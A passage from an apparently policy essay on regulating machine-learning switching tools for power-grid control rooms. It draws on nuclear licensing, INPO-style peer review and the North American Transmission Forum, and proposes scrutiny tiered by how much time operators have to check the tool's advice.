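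Refusing a plan can also do harm. After several failures, every available plan may break the N-1 criterion, and the operator may have to use the least bad one. The operator should therefore be able to overrule the check, perhaps with a second person's agreement.

Finally, operators could record why they reject a recommendation. If they keep rejecting plans that use one substation because its breaker sticks, engineers can add that fact to the tool's data. Choosing a reason from a list and adding a line of text might take 20 seconds, and in an emergency the operator could do it afterwards. Like the European duty to justify declining a regional proposal, this wouldn't catch bad advice that operators accept, so engineers would also have to review a random sample of accepted recommendations.

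The independent refusal probably offers the most protection for the resources it requires, because it is based on the grid's actual condition when the operator has to decide. The other practices depend mostly on how well past tests represent current conditions.

### Objections to borrowing from nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's design stays much the same for years, while a grid's layout changes from hour to hour. A network with 3,000 lines has about 4.5 million possible pairs of lines that could be out of service, even before accounting for demand or weather. No test before approval could cover every case. This is a serious objection to licensing a tool once and never checking it again, but a weak objection to checking every plan. A regulator could also approve a tool for a stated range of conditions and require it to stop running outside them. Operators would then lose the tool in unusual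 conditions, when they might most want help, so they would still need to be able to work without it.

Grid rules also cover hundreds of companies, some of them very small. A rural cooperative cannot employ a team of ML specialists, but exempting it would be risky because trouble at one company can spread to its neighbours, as it did in 2003. It would make more sense for the vendor to test the general method once, on a shared benchmark, and for each company to then test its local version. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a possible starting point for the benchmark, a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The French TSO, RTE, launched the series with partners to test learned control of a grid's layout. The local test would still be necessary, because the same method trained on two networks can give different advice.

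Another objection is that an examination samples a person's knowledge and gives a regulator almost no information about how software fails. That is correct, so licensing operators cannot replace testing the tool. A colleague on the next shift may not share an operator's misunderstanding, but a defective model can give the same bad advice on every shift and at every company that uses the same version. Testing the software alone cannot show whether people catch its errors, however, so the company needs both licensed operators and tested software.

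The hazards differ too. A reactor accident can make land unusable for decades. Most blackouts end within hours or days, although people can die in them. Shutting down a reactor usually makes it safer, but refusing to switch a line to relieve an overload leaves the overload in place. These differences justify a lower standard of proof for most grid tools. They also mean that the operator needs another remedy ready, such as redispatch, if a plan fails the check.

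Slow approval could also keep useful tools out of control rooms. The review of Limerick's new controls took more than three years. According to AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project, conventional control room tools support robust decisions but can be too slow for real-time choices about the network's layout.

A rough calculation shows when a delay might be worth it. If a switching tool would save €10 million a year, a three-year review costs €30 million in lost savings. If a blackout would cost €2 billion, the review pays for itself only if it lowers the probability that the tool causes one by at least 1.5 percentage points over the tool's life. A reduction that large is conceivable for software that opens lines by itself, but hard to believe for an advisory tool whose plans already go through an independent check and then an operator. Companies could recover some of the lost time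 by running the tool in the background during the review, with nobody acting on its advice, and comparing its plans with what operators did.

### Would a regulator have enough staff?

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Its September 2026 report, *Nuclear Power*, found that the NRC had lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A 2024 law had given the agency new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the power to award bonuses, paying 18 people a total of $335,000. The NRC had also repeatedly delayed a planning tool meant to identify its most critical staffing needs, which it now expects to finish by the end of 2026.

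GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had already described trouble hiring and keeping the people needed to license advanced reactors. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut 196 full-time posts, or 7% of the workforce, according to FedScoop.

GAO's findings on the NRC's workforce show that even a long-established licensing agency can struggle to keep experienced people. A grid regulator would need staff who understand both power systems and ML, and would have to compete with technology companies for them. GAO examined the NRC's workforce as a whole, so its findings do not prove that a licensing scheme for grid software would fail.

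The number of reviewers a regulator would need depends mainly on how often tools change and how thoroughly it reviews each update. Suppose 100 companies each use two tools and update each one four times a year, producing 800 versions a year to review. If a review takes one person six months, the regulator needs 400 full-time reviewers. If it takes a week, about 17 are enough, but they will mostly be checking the company's paperwork.

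### Can companies inspect each other?

Much of the oversight of American nuclear plants comes from the industry itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO teams visit each plant, compare its performance with INPO's own objectives and pass on good practices from elsewhere. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported in 2011 that INPO inspected 104 reactors every 24 months.

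Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The companies oversee INPO, yet they gave it enough authority to press individual members to change, as the NRC explained in a 2007 national report. They did so because an accident at one plant could damage them all. Insurers also refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

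The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process for examining plants "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO. An operator's federal licence therefore rests partly on training reviewed by INPO, an industry body.

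The evidence that this works is favourable but not conclusive. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits self-regulation with much of the industry's improvement after Three Mile Island. Camacho also cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But a model depends on its assumptions. The NRC also introduced its own stricter rules on training and simulators during the same years, and INPO's effect is hard to separate from theirs because nobody can observe the same industry without INPO.

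Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO had been evaluating the plant for years. In a presentation, Ellis, a former head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

New companies might not join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several others were considering it, and Oklo hoped to join in 2026. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending plans to reduce NRC inspections. If inspections fall while some newcomers stay outside INPO, those companies could get less scrutiny from both.

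After the 2010 oil spill, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill asked whether the oil industry could copy INPO. Its *Safety is not proprietary* calls for a fundamental change in the oil industry's safety culture, alongside stronger government oversight. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission saw three parallels: the worst company can ruin the reputation of the rest, companies in both industries need the government's permission to operate, and no government body can match their expertise. But it considered the nuclear industry unusually easy to organise, with only 26 utilities at 66 sites.

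The North American Transmission Forum is the grid's version of INPO. T&D World's *Grid* describes week-long reviews in which about 20 specialists, mostly from other members, visit a company. The Forum grew from 16 members in 2006 to 74, which together had about 80% of the high-voltage line length in the United States and Canada. *The quest for continuous improvement* (Cusack, 2023) describes the first review at Minnkota Power Cooperative in North Dakota, a four-day visit during which one group of 16 visitors toured a substation to see how its equipment had changed.

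Growing membership suggests that companies find the reviews useful, but it does not show that the reviews prevent outages. A proper test would compare the change in outages at companies after their reviews with the change at similar companies that had none. The Forum, like INPO, keeps its findings confidential, which encourages members to be frank about their weaknesses but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the results.

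The reputational pressure that keeps nuclear operators committed to INPO is weaker among grid companies. A blackout in Ohio is unlikely to close a transmission company in Oregon, because customers cannot do without the lines. But neighbours on the same grid are physically connected, so each has a direct interest in whether the other's switching tool is safe.

Peer reviewers could be particularly good at finding faults in a product that several companies use. If the switching tool recommended an insecure plan at one company, a reviewer from that company could ask the next company reviewed to try the same case. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that the voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power offer lessons for AI developers. Peer review does not cover companies that decline to take part, so it works better as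 an addition to mandatory rules than as a replacement.

### Matching the scrutiny to the tool

One compromise would be to require strict approval only for closed-loop tools. This would spare regulators most of the 800 reviews and let advisory tools enter control rooms quickly, but a company could keep an operator in the process just to avoid the stricter rules. If a tool makes 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, the operator has an average of 3.6 minutes for each one, even if they do no other work. The tool would in practice be running the grid, even though the operator still approved every action.

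A better scale would also include how much time the operator has to check the advice and how much damage a mistake could do. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators took a similar approach in their joint principles. The draft guidelines on the EU AI Act also distinguish tools that inform people from tools with a direct safety function, but they do not use the time available for checking as a separate test.

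| Use of the tool | Check before use | Checks during use |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents or planning studies | The company's own software tests | Corrections when staff find errors |
| Advice that operators have time to check | Simulator tests by the company, with the records open to auditors | Independent refusal, operator tests and retesting after changes |
| Advice that operators must accept or reject almost at once | An outside reviewer examines the tests | The same, plus regular review of accepted advice |
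| Software that switches lines by itself | A regulator approves it for one network and a stated range of conditions | Automatic refusal, tight limits at first and new approval for major changes |

These rules would need a body to write and enforce them. For frontier AI, Lawfare discusses a proposal for a private, government-supervised regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. NERC, supervised by FERC, already plays a similar role for the North American grid, and it could write a standard on ML tools without licensing each product. Europe has no single body with NERC's combination of roles, but national regulators could start by asking TSOs for their test records.

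The switching tool would probably start in the table's second row. If it performed well for several years, the company might ask to let it open lines without an operator. Its record as an adviser would be useful evidence, but would make the tool look safer than it was, because operators had been rejecting some of its bad plans. The regulator would need to see the results of running those rejected plans on the simulator.
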